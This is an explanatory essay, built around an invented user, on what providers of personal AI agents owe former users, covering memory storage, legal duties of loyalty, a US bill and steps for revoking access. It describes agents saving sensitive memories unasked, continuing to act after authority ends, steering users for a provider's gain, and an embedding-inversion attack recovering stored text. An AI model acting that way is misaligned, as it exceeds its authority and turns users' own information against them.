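# What a Personalized AI Agent Owes a Former User

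## What a personal agent learns and how the relationship ends

A personal AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks for one person, such as sorting email, booking travel or looking for a flat, and keeps information about that person between sessions. It needs a record of the user's habits, contacts and limits to avoid asking the same questions every week. The company that runs the agent (the provider) holds this record, which stays on its machines when the user changes service, changes job or dies. The question is what anyone still owes a former user, meaning a person for whom an agent once acted and no longer does.

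In *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, Frazier and Joseph (2025) illustrate the problem with a human executive assistant who has worked for the same manager for years. The assistant knows to book the aisle seat and can recite the manager's social security number, last three addresses and mother's maiden name, though the manager never asked the assistant to memorise any of it. The manager is then offered a better job, but the assistant can't come along. The manager mostly worries about losing the assistant and how much it would be worth paying to bring them too, and has never considered that the assistant will still know those personal details.

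The comparison with a human assistant is inexact in two ways. A provider poses a greater risk to the former user because it can copy a record exactly and use the same machines to serve thousands of other customers, some of whom may be bargaining with that user. A human assistant forgets things and usually moves on to just one new boss. But a provider can at least try to delete its database, which is not possible with a person's memory.

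Maya, an invented user, had a personal agent for 18 months. Over 6,000 conversation turns (a turn is one message from her and one reply), the system wrote 900 memories about her. She told it about a health condition and said she would pay at most £1,650 a month in rent. Then she left for another service, and some time later a letting agency became a customer of her old provider. If that agency ever has a flat to let to Maya, knowing her limit is worth money to it, because a letting agent who knows she can pay £1,650 has little reason to settle for £1,550.

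### The layers of a learned profile

A user's learned profile is everything the provider's system holds because of that user. It consists of several kinds of copy in different places, and one remark can end up in all of them. Suppose Maya typed during her flat search that her health condition made the commute hard and that she could pay at most £1,650 a month for somewhere nearer work.

The most obvious copy of what a user tells an agent is the message itself, in the stored conversation. Loomba and Leong (2026) write in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a law firm's explainer, that the model almost never changes when people talk to it, although many assume it changes a little each time. The application stores text and sends the relevant parts to the unchanged model with each new message. This matters legally because text in searchable storage looks much like any other database of personal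 information, with the usual duties of access, correction and deletion.

The system then writes derived memories from conversations, which are summaries, facts or inferences drawn from earlier records. Maya's might read "Maya has a health condition and can pay at most £1,650 a month in rent." This leaves out her commute and the fact that she was talking about one search in a particular year. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found a similar loss of context in real ChatGPT memories, where passing questions about symptoms had become entries describing lasting conditions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, separates facts, which an agent weighs as evidence, from preferences, which it applies as standing instructions. Maya's rent limit would work as an instruction, so the agent would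 leave more expensive flats out of every later search without telling her.

Many systems find relevant notes by searching an index of embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Because people can't read these lists, some companies have treated them as safe to keep. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested whether someone who had obtained only the numbers could recover the text. Their program guesses the text, runs the guess through the same embedding model, compares the result with the target numbers and corrects the guess, up to five times. On 800 short health-related prompts, it recovered 47.4% exactly (ignoring capitals and stray spaces) from one of OpenAI's embedding models, and 31.6% from one made by the French company Mistral. The prompts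 were 60 to 80 characters long, and the note about Maya is 71. However, they were not medical records, and stock phrasing may have made some of them easy to guess. Elaasar and Lopes also did not separately measure how often the program recovered figures within the text, and the figure in Maya's note is what a letting agency would want. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in systems that search stored text, points out that these databases also hold the original passages, so an intruder might not need to reconstruct them from embeddings.

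A provider could also tune the model itself to one person. One method trains a private adapter, a small set of extra model weights fitted to a single user's history. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compares such an adapter, which took 4.19 million numbers per user, with the paper's own method, which shares nearly all of the adjustment across users and fits only eight numbers to each person. Either way, Maya's remark would become a slight influence on the agent's answers rather than a sentence anyone could look up. This is laboratory work, and it doesn't show that consumer assistants are tuned this way. User data more ordinarily enters model weights through general training. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use personal users' chats and remembered information to improve its models if a setting allows it.

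Connected apps may also hold copies of what the agent has learned. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who asks the design service Canva for a business flyer, and says Canva may draw on a stored memory that the user runs a dog-walking business. A property-search app could receive Maya's £1,650 in the same way, and the app's own terms would then govern it. Apps also send information to ChatGPT, and it stays in the conversation until OpenAI receives an instruction to delete the chat.

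Deleting one of these layers doesn't necessarily delete the others. In ChatGPT, a memory the system made from a conversation can remain after the user deletes that conversation, and the conversation remains if the user deletes only the memory. The "Don't mention this again" option changes later answers but doesn't delete any sources. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary of memories users can inspect may omit things the system can still use. Users also have to disconnect apps and delete memories separately, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*.

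Besides memory in the ordinary sense, Ding and colleagues include login credentials, permissions, half-finished tasks and triggers in what persists. Triggers are stored conditions that set the agent working without a new request. If Maya's old agent still had access to her email and a standing order to enquire about any flat under £1,650, it could keep writing to landlords in her name after she had left. In the 435 works they coded, Ding and colleagues found more research on accumulating and retrieving such information than on governing it or giving it up.

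### What ChatGPT had stored about 80 people

The best evidence on what these records contain comes from users who obtained their own and gave them to researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited people through Prolific, a site that pays volunteers to take part in research, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants requested their data from OpenAI under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, which gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. They uploaded what OpenAI sent and received $5 for the conversations. Between July 2025 and January 2026, 300 people did this. They averaged about 2,750 turns over roughly two years, or about 4 a day, so Maya's 11 or so a day makes her a heavy but plausible user.

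Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) examined 80 of these donors in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. ChatGPT saved memories through an internal tool, and each save left a trace in the donated files, so the researchers could match every memory to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories for 65 of the donors and none for the other 15.

Few users had asked for these memories. Only 84 of the 2,050, about 4%, followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember", "save" or "note that", and only 25 people had made any such request. A word list will miss requests that users phrase differently ("from now on, use British spelling"), so the true share is probably higher. But Zaman and Hoque found a similar share, 4.64%, in a larger group, with 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their list covered four languages and allowed for misspellings. If users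 had requested most of the memories in either group, the lists would have had to miss about ten requests for every one they caught, which is hard to believe.

Dash and colleagues found that 28% of the memories they studied contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and that 7% (151 memories) fell into the law's special categories, which include health, sexual orientation and political opinions. Health was the most common special category. Of the 65 people with memories, 35 had at least one in a special category. Just over half of the memories recorded something about the user's state of mind, most often a desire.

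OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. Yet even if all 84 requested memories were sensitive, 67 of the 151 sensitive memories would have been saved without a detected request. The figure of 151 is uncertain because a language model sorted the memories and agreed with the human checkers only about three-quarters of the time. Zaman and Hoque report a far higher share of health-related memories, 41%, but most of that comes from counting age, gender or occupation as health information when it gave context to a health question. Their two narrower categories, symptoms and stigmatised conditions, make up just under 4% of entries, which is close to the smaller study's figure of about 4.5% for health data.

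Most memories reflected what people had typed. When Dash and colleagues had a language model compare each memory with the user's full history, it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 14% as logical inferences. The remaining 9% had weak support or none. After one person asked for bands like Nirvana, the system recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess. If Maya's 900 memories followed the same pattern, she would have asked for about 36 of them, and about 80 would be based on little or nothing she had said.

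Her total is far above the average of 32 among donors who had any memories. A total that high fits an agent that writes notes constantly, and ChatGPT has moved in that direction. *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement from OpenAI, describes a new system in which a background process assembles memory from many conversations without being asked. Both studies counted entries in the older system of saved notes, so the 4% can't be assumed to apply to the new one, though it is hard to see why the share of memories that users requested would have risen.

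### How the relationship ends

Switching agents, as Maya did, changes the least at the old provider. Her account can stay open with every layer in place, while the new agent starts from nothing unless someone transfers her profile. Frazier and Joseph expect the prospect of starting over to keep people with agents they would otherwise leave. Closing the account, by contrast, starts the deletion process. OpenAI says it removes deleted chats and files within 30 days, except material it has separated from the account or needs for legal or security reasons.

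When someone leaves a job where they used an agent, the employer may have its own claim to what the agent learned at work. The employer is a deployer, an organisation that gives people an agent supplied by a separate provider. Work and personal information can become mixed before the employee leaves. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, an employee who merges a personal account into the company's workspace moves all earlier conversations and memories there and cannot undo the merge. The memories remain if the company stops paying, but they are permanently deleted if it deletes the workspace, even if the employee wanted to keep them.

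When the user dies, they can no longer consent or object, and an heir may want the profile or want it deleted. Frazier and Joseph ask whether people should be able to name such an heir in advance, as Google's Inactive Account Manager already allows. If the provider closes, users may have little time to retrieve anything, and the company that owed them duties may soon no longer exist. If another company buys the provider, the profile passes to an owner the user never chose.

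### Who is who in law, and what a former user might want

A principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. Maya was one, and the letting agency is one now. In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for another, whereas the agent here is software that books flats. A fiduciary is someone whom the law requires to put another's interests first within a relationship of trust, as a solicitor must with a client. Most businesses are not fiduciaries of their customers, so a shop can charge what it likes for an umbrella when it rains.

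Data protection law distinguishes between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. An employer that sends its staff's details to a payroll firm is the controller, and the payroll firm is the processor. Maya's provider looks like a controller because it decided that its system would write memories about her and what to do with them. A company that merely rents storage to the provider looks like a processor. These roles depend on who makes the decisions about data, so they don't settle whether the provider is a fiduciary, which concerns whose interests come first.

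Whoever has the duties, a former user might want four things from them. She might want her profile in a form her next agent can use, or she might want it deleted. She might want silence about anything that isn't deleted. And she might want loyalty, meaning that her old provider doesn't use what it learned from her to help someone else against her. Silence alone wouldn't secure loyalty, because an agent working for the letting agency could hold out for exactly £1,650 without disclosing where the figure came from.

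Maya can't always have all four. If deletion comes first, there is nothing left to hand over. A full handover can break someone else's confidence, because a profile may mix an employer's secrets with the user's own preferences. Frazier and Joseph raise this risk about transfers between agents. Deletion can also conflict with loyalty. To notice that the letting agency is dealing with a former user, the provider needs some record that Maya was one, and she may have asked it to delete that record. If the deletion were complete, this would hardly matter, because her £1,650 limit would be gone too. But if a copy survives in an index or an adapter, the provider may still hold the limit and no longer be able to tell whose it was.

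## Who owes the duties: the software, its provider or the deployer

Maya, the invented user, dealt with her agent for 18 months and never with anyone at the company behind it. If the letting agency learned that she could pay £1,650, she might well feel that the agent had betrayed her, but she couldn't sue it. Only a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company, can owe a legal duty. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, adds that an agent has no assets, so it couldn't pay even if she won.

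In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after flying. When Moffatt brought a claim, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but if they accepted the airline's argument, any company could avoid keeping a promise by having software make it.

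The law could change to make software a legal person, as it did with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but the proposal never became law. One problem is that whoever set up such a person would also decide how much money it had. Compulsory insurance would help, but the provider would presumably pay the premiums, so it would be simpler to hold the provider responsible.

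Genasci Smith and colleagues would put the duty on developers, who train the underlying model, and deployers, who turn it into an agent for users. They use "deployer" broadly enough to include Maya's provider and probably also an employer that gives its staff an agent. Maya's provider is the obvious candidate because it holds her profile and decides what happens to it. If it built the agent on another company's model, that company may never have stored anything she typed, in which case it has nothing to delete. An employer that can read, export or delete the agent's memories of its staff has enough control to owe them something, but one that only pays for the agent has much less control.

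### Whether the provider already owes loyalty

Lawyers and estate agents owe their clients loyalty because they are agents in the legal sense, so the quickest way for Maya to establish that her provider owed her loyalty would be to show that it was her agent too. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, agency arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the control requirement will probably defeat claims against developers and deployers, because it requires the user to control the agent's actions directly. Maya could tell her AI agent to look for flats near the office, but she had no say in how the company ran it or stored her words.

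This may be too pessimistic. Clients don't supervise their lawyers' every step either, and the Restatement mainly requires a right to give instructions as the work goes on, which Maya had. Agreement looks like the bigger obstacle, because the provider agreed to supply her with a service but may never have agreed to act for her.

It is also unclear whose agent the software would be. It typically follows standing instructions from the provider, sometimes more from an employer, and then the user's requests, and these can conflict. Some critics conclude that the relationship is too poorly defined to build duties on yet. They have a point that the limits of the agent's authority are unclear. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected, and the main bill before Congress leaves open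 when an agent can legally bind its user. But this uncertainty matters less for a former user, because whether a provider may use Maya's rent limit against her doesn't depend on exactly which hotels an agent may book.

Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), finds agency law useful for describing the problem, since an AI agent may know more than its principal, has discretion and may not be loyal, but doubts its remedies. People who hire human agents can pay them by results, monitor them and punish them if they cheat. Kolt argues that these methods may fail with software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Pay and punishment should still work if the duty falls on the provider, which has money to lose. Monitoring remains difficult because Maya can't see what the letting agency's agent knows about her.

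A court could also find a duty without deciding that the provider was an agent. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), the English Court of Appeal described a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another in circumstances that give rise to trust and confidence. Maya's best argument would start from how the company presented the product and how she relied on it. The company offered her a personal assistant, invited her to connect her email and encouraged her to tell the assistant what she needed. She had no practical way to check what happened to the information she gave it. Few people would doubt that the same offer from a person in an office created some duty.

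Reliance mattered less in the Air Canada decision. The tribunal held that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was providing a service to a consumer. The airline had to pay because it hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. A duty of care also requires much less of a business than a duty of loyalty. A mechanic has to repair the brakes competently but doesn't have to put the customer's interests before the garage's.

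Providers' terms of service make it harder to establish a duty of loyalty. They disclaim such duties, usually by describing the product as a tool supplied as is and leaving users to check the results. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't use its terms to escape the duty to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer. The duty of loyalty is less secure because a contract can shape it. In *Kelly v Cooper* (1992), a dispute about estate agents in Bermuda, the Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, held that an agent's fiduciary duties have to fit the terms of the contract. If a provider advertises a devoted assistant but describes a mere tool in the small print, a court might hold it to the advertising, though Maya would risk a lot in legal fees by suing on that basis.

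### Information fiduciaries and the problem of shareholders

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that online companies should owe their users fiduciary duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though lighter ones than a doctor owes patients. Like patients, users depend on someone who knows far more about them than they know in return, and the companies encourage their trust. Under Balkin's proposal, companies could still make money from personal data, but they couldn't win people's trust and then use what they had learned against them. The idea suits a personal agent better than a search engine or a social network, because the agent's whole purpose is to act for the user.

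Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen criticized the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of companies registered in Delaware, as many large American businesses are, owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that a company such as Facebook, which made its money by holding people's attention and selling advertising, could not also be loyal to its users in any serious sense. They feared that the fiduciary label would make such companies look trustworthy without changing their business model, and would distract lawmakers from stronger measures against their market power.

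Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors may pursue profit only within the law. A legal duty to users would limit what directors can do for shareholders, just as employment law does. Genasci Smith and colleagues point to health care and finance, where duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. These replies seem to show that the two loyalties are legally compatible. They do less to address incentives, because a company that profits from steering its users always has a reason to steer them as much as it can get away with.

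Genasci Smith and colleagues illustrate that incentive with Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent launched in April 2025 that buys products from other retailers' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. The agent gives shoppers more choice, but Amazon can also collect data on purchases from its competitors and could steer shoppers towards its advertisers. They don't show that Amazon has steered shoppers this way, but they object that shoppers can't tell, because Amazon doesn't disclose how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives.

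Maya's problem would remain even if her provider had no shareholders or advertisers. A cooperative funded by subscriptions would still have Maya as a former customer and the letting agency as a current one, and the agency would still gain from knowing her limit. Khan and Pozen's objection is strong against advertising businesses, but it doesn't address this conflict between customers.

### A statutory duty of loyalty

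Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose the duty by statute, so that users wouldn't have to rely on a court finding an agency relationship. Developers and deployers would have to disclose commercial relationships that might influence an agent's choices. They would also have to get explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions and keep the agent from steering users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm users' interests. Disclosure alone wouldn't be enough, because users may never see the options an agent passed over.

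A former user would benefit most from the proposed rule on data. Companies could use what they collect through an agent only to carry out the user's instructions, and would need informed consent for anything else, including training models. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare a company that breaks this rule to a lawyer who uses a client's information to trade shares or help another client. The lawyer breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. On the same principle, Maya wouldn't have to prove that she could have got the flat for £1,550.

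However, the duty would apply only when an agent acts within the authority the user has given it. The model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, the American law on workplace pensions, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. The duty would also start with sectors that are already regulated, such as health care and finance, so it might not cover a search for a flat at first. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the duty to govern every later use of the data, which ought to protect Maya after she leaves, but they don't discuss users who have withdrawn their authority. It would be odd if a company could escape the duty by waiting for the user to leave.

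They also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough to enforce it, since users rarely see a breach and each user loses little. Maya might lose £100 a month, or £1,200 over a year's tenancy, which would cover little of a solicitor's fees. In the United States, the FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. But the 2024 AI cases that Genasci Smith and colleagues cite concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its AI lawyer, and it is unclear whether the FTC would treat an agent's disloyalty as unfair.

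### The AI AGENT Act

The most direct attempt to put such duties into American law is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced without cosponsors as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026. The bill was still pending in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described it that summer. It will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

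Much of the bill concerns competition. Senator Mark Warner's ACCESS Act of 2019 would have made large social media platforms let users take their data to competing services, according to Tech Policy Press's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*. The new bill would make large online platforms admit a user's chosen agent on the same terms as the user. A discussion draft from June set the threshold at more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. In return for this access, the agent's provider would have to register with the FTC, which could remove it from the register if it or its agents broke their duties. Warner's office describes these obligations as a duty of loyalty to the user in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), but uses the more cautious phrase "fiduciary-like" in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), written for the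 June draft.

Under the U.S. Senate draft of June, an agent may collect, use or share a user's data only as reasonably necessary for the services the user delegated to it. It also may not use, share or retain the data for advertising, behavioural profiling, sale or any other secondary commercial purpose. Maya never asked anyone to bargain on behalf of a letting agency, so these limits should rule out using her £1,650 for that, provided they still apply after she leaves. But the word "retain" appears only in the ban on commercial purposes, so a provider that left her 900 memories on a server for no particular reason might not be breaking the rule.

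The limits also cover only data that the user provided or that the agent accessed on her behalf. Maya provided the £1,650 figure, but the system guessed that she would pay more for a flat next to her office, so a provider could argue that the guess falls outside the rule. That might be a large gap, since Dash and colleagues classed about 23% of the ChatGPT memories they examined as inferences or as having weak or no support in what the user had typed.

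Another duty forbids an agent to handle a user's accounts and online dealings in ways that benefit the agent at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Taken literally, the part about benefit misses the main danger, which is that the agent's provider might gain from a bad deal, since the program itself can't. The duty also covers only the user's own accounts and dealings. An agent that bargained against Maya for the letting agency wouldn't be managing her affairs, so she would have to rely on the limits on data.

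An agent may not transfer its authority to another company or AI system without the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the recipient takes on the same duties. This would stop Maya's old provider from passing her email login to a partner without asking her. It doesn't directly cover what the agent has learned about her, such as her rent limit, because that knowledge isn't a form of authority. The limits on sharing data would have to cover it.

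No contract, terms of service or user consent could waive or limit any of these duties, so the draft would restrict providers' disclaimers more than existing law does. It is also stricter than the Stanford proposal, which allows other uses of data with informed consent. Under the draft, Maya couldn't let her provider use her conversations for advertising in return for a cheaper subscription. Most people accept terms without reading them, so if users could waive the duties, providers would probably put a waiver in the small print. The ban does, however, restrict the few users who would read such an offer and want to accept it. Providers could still charge fees, and Warner's office suggests that they could show advertising based on the current task or even earn commission, as long as the agent doesn't put the user's interests second.

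The draft places most of these duties on the agent, though software can't owe anything. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and for enforcement purposes the agents' violations count as the provider's own when they form a "pattern or practice". If an agent leaked Maya's limit once, the provider could answer that its measures were reasonable and that one leak is not a pattern. A separate clause requires the FTC to make rules for removing any provider whose agent has violated the duties. That clause doesn't mention a pattern, so it fits poorly with the enforcement provision. It would be simpler to put the duties directly on the provider, as Genasci Smith and colleagues propose. An employer might owe these duties too, because the draft counts anyone who "operates or offers" an agent as a provider.

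The FTC would handle enforcement and would have to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, which could make a careless provider's mistakes very expensive. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue. A provider with a certificate from an approved outside body would be presumed to have complied unless the FTC showed otherwise.

The draft has little about what happens to the data when a user leaves. The FTC would have to ensure that people can easily revoke an agent's authority and that platforms are told promptly, so that they can shut the agent out. But no provision specifies what the provider must then delete from its records or return to the user. The closest provision is a duty to keep records of the agent's actions and supply them on request, except for any that the user has told the agent to delete. This implies that Maya could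 have part of the activity log removed, but it doesn't require anyone to erase the agent's memories of her.

The introduced bill, S. 5051, appears to leave the same gap. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary covers the ban on retaining data for advertising, profiling and unrelated commercial purposes, and the revocation of an agent's access, but mentions no duty to delete or return a user's data on revocation. The summary may have omitted such a duty, but that would be surprising for a firm that advises technology companies, and the introduced bill is 25 pages long, the same as the June draft.

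### What Maya could rely on today

Maya has some protection whether or not her provider is a fiduciary. If she lives in England, the UK's version of the GDPR applies to the provider as the controller of her data. The provider needs a lawful basis and a specific purpose for using the data, must keep it secure and may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. These duties last as long as the provider holds the data, even after she closes her account. The provider must also treat her fairly, which might rule out using her limit against her, but the law doesn't require it to put her interests first. A separate duty of confidence may protect what she told the agent in private.

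If an employer supplied Maya's agent and made the decisions about her data, the employer would be the controller and the provider would be its processor. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, their contract must require the provider to delete or return the data when the service ends, unless the law requires it to keep a copy. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act has no such clause. Article 28 lets the employer choose between deletion and return, and Maya might want the option it doesn't choose.

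The table below assumes that Maya lives in England and signed up for the agent herself. It is uncertain how far the two American proposals would protect someone in England, so their rows show what a comparable law would give her.

| Source of the duty | Who owes it | What Maya could claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The provider | The promised service, performed with reasonable care and skill | The terms usually disclaim any duty of loyalty |
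| Data protection law | The provider, as controller | Lawful, fair, limited and secure use of her data for as long as the provider holds it | No general duty to put her interests first |
| Existing fiduciary law | The provider, if a court finds that it undertook to act for her | Loyalty, including no use of her rent limit for another customer | An uncertain claim, which the provider's terms may defeat |
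| Proposal by Genasci Smith and colleagues | The agent's developer and deployer | Use of her data only for her instructions, unless she gives informed consent | Not law, and likely to start with health care and finance |
| AI AGENT Act, June 2026 draft | The agent on paper, with the provider responsible for reasonable measures and for patterns of violations | Limits on data use, no transfer of authority without her permission, and no waiver | Not law, with no stated duty to delete or return her data when she leaves |

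## Ending the agent's access and handing over what it learned

Maya, the invented user, wants to take her profile to a new agent and then have the old provider delete its copy. The safest order is to stop the old agent from acting and collecting data, export the profile, check the export, and only then ask for deletion.

Ending the agent's access comes first, because an agent that can still use her email can go on writing to landlords while she waits for her files, and deletion comes last because it can't be undone. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, an export can take up to seven days to arrive, the download link then expires after 24 hours, and the file can't restore chats the user has already deleted. According to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, its link also lasts 24 hours and may work only once. If Anthropic sent the link because a personal account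 closed, it can't resend the export once it has deleted the account's data. Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* found that a quarter of companies failed to fulfil requests under American state privacy laws, though these weren't specifically AI companies.

Maya should wait until after the export to switch off the agent's memory. If a ChatGPT user turns off the setting that lets it refer to past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. A user who turns everything off first could therefore lose the part of the profile that is hardest to rebuild. The old agent may also need its memory to write a summary for the new one. In the meantime, Maya should cut the agent off from her other accounts and give it no new tasks. If it is halfway through something with a deadline, such as a tenancy application due on Friday, she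 should finish that herself.

To check the export, she has to open it. She could search for one conversation from each of the 18 months, including the one about her rent limit, and count the memories to see whether there are about 900.

People who use an agent at work have less control. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* directs members of business workspaces to the workspace owner to export data or delete an account. Anyone about to merge a personal ChatGPT account into an employer's workspace should export their data first, because earlier download links may stop working once the personal workspace is gone.

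### Taking back the agent's keys

When Maya connected her email, the email company probably gave her provider a token, a long string of characters that allows limited access to her account until it expires or the company cancels it. There are usually two kinds. An access token lets the agent into the account for perhaps an hour, and a refresh token, which can last for months, is used to get new access tokens. Under the technical standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (2013), a service that cancels a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens that came from it, if it can. Otherwise the agent may still have access until the last one expires.

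Maya should press "disconnect" in the agent's settings and also cancel the token with the email company. The button might delete only the provider's own copy of the token. Cancelling it with the email company disables every copy, including any that the agent passed to a sub-agent, a second program that does part of a job for it.

None of this helps if she gave the agent her password. In March 2026, the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), a nonprofit that works with technology companies on moving personal data, described people giving their local files and login details to an agent called OpenClaw. DTI considered this wildly insecure in *A turning point for AI portability*. Someone who has shared a password this way needs to change it and sign out of every device, because a browser the agent has logged in may stay logged in after the change.

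Cancelling a token may make scheduled tasks fail, but it doesn't remove them. Maya's standing order to enquire about any flat under £1,650 could start running again if she reconnected her email a year later. If the order uses a property site's enquiry form, it might not need her email at all. She has to delete such tasks separately, along with any alerts or accounts that sub-agents set up on other sites. Disconnecting an app also doesn't remove what the agent has already fetched from it.

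Maya can't cancel access she doesn't know about, and her provider is the only party likely to have a list of the tokens, tasks, sub-agents and outside accounts that her agent has used. Providers should give every departing user such a list.

### Telling the people the agent dealt with

Even after all this, a landlord might hold Maya to something the agent agreed to. The law here concerns agents in the legal sense. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act. With narrow exceptions, the principal can revoke this authority at any time, regardless of their contract, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

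Actual authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal no longer wants it to act. A human assistant whose boss had hired a replacement and asked for all the files back would probably realize this. Software may not, so Maya should revoke its authority expressly. Because the software isn't a legal person, she presumably has to notify the provider. Typing "stop acting for me" into the chat ought to be enough, because the provider offered the chat as the way to give instructions, but the provider could argue that no employee saw the message. A dated email to the provider would avoid that argument.

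The landlord may still be able to rely on apparent authority, which exists when a principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that someone has authority to act for the principal. It lasts until the belief stops being reasonable, so a private message from Maya to her provider doesn't end it. English law is similar. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband led a trader to believe that his wife could order goods on his account. He then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but the trader didn't know and kept supplying her. The Court of Appeal made the husband pay.

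Suppose Maya's agent exchanged ten emails with a landlord in spring, using her email address. In June, after she has left the service, the agent agrees to reserve a flat at £1,600 a month and promises a holding deposit, which in England can be up to a week's rent, or about £369 here. The landlord has good reason to think Maya agreed. She may have to pay and then try to recover the money from the provider, whose agent no longer had authority to act for her. A court might decide that apparent authority doesn't apply to software and treat the emails as Maya's own, but she would be no better off.

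So she should write to everyone the agent was dealing with to say that it no longer acts for her. She will need its activity log to identify them, which is another reason to export before deleting. Online platforms are less of a worry, because cancelling the agent's login shuts it out even if nobody reads her message, and the AI AGENT Act would also require prompt notice to them.

### What the GDPR makes the provider hand over

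Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a right to data portability, and the UK's version gives Maya the same right. It covers a record only if the record is personal data about her that she provided. The provider must also process the record by automated means, as an agent does, and its legal basis for doing so must be her consent or a contract with her. This last condition can exclude records that the provider keeps on another basis, such as logs for detecting fraud.

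If a record meets these conditions, the provider must give it to her free in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and must not hinder her from passing it on. The provider normally has a month to do this, or up to three months for a complex request. She can also ask it to send the data directly to her new provider where this is technically feasible. Few companies do so, according to DTI, which finds it hard to imagine that feasibility is still the obstacle.

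The main difficulty is how to interpret the word "provided". The Article 29 Working Party, which then represented the EU's data protection regulators, interpreted it fairly broadly in its *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2017). The Working Party included both what people type and what a service observes while they use it, such as the heart rate a fitness tracker records. It excluded what the company infers or derives from this data, such as a credit score or a profile from a personalisation system, because the company creates that information itself.

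The line between provided and inferred data is hard to draw for an agent's memories. The system wrote "Maya can pay at most £1,650 a month in rent", but Maya supplied the fact. A paraphrase like this should still count as provided, because otherwise any provider could avoid its Article 20 duty by storing paraphrases. The guess that she would pay more for a flat next to her office is plainly an inference. If her 900 memories followed the pattern that Dash and colleagues found in ChatGPT, about 690 would restate what she had said and about 210 would be inferences or have little support. The guidelines predate agents that write notes about their users, so a provider could dispute whether even the 690 count as provided.

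The agent's replies raise a similar problem. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) says that AI output often falls outside the right. That may be legally correct, but a transcript without the agent's replies would be close to useless.

Article 15, the right of access that the ChatGPT data donors used, fills much of the gap. It covers personal data from any source, including inferences about Maya. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. So Maya can ask for the other 210 memories and pass them on herself.

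Article 15 is weaker in form because the provider could send a PDF and doesn't have to transfer anything directly. But this matters less than it used to. DTI's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* suggests that AI services may be able to take in data without first agreeing on a shared data model, and a language model can read 900 memories in a PDF about as well as in a database file.

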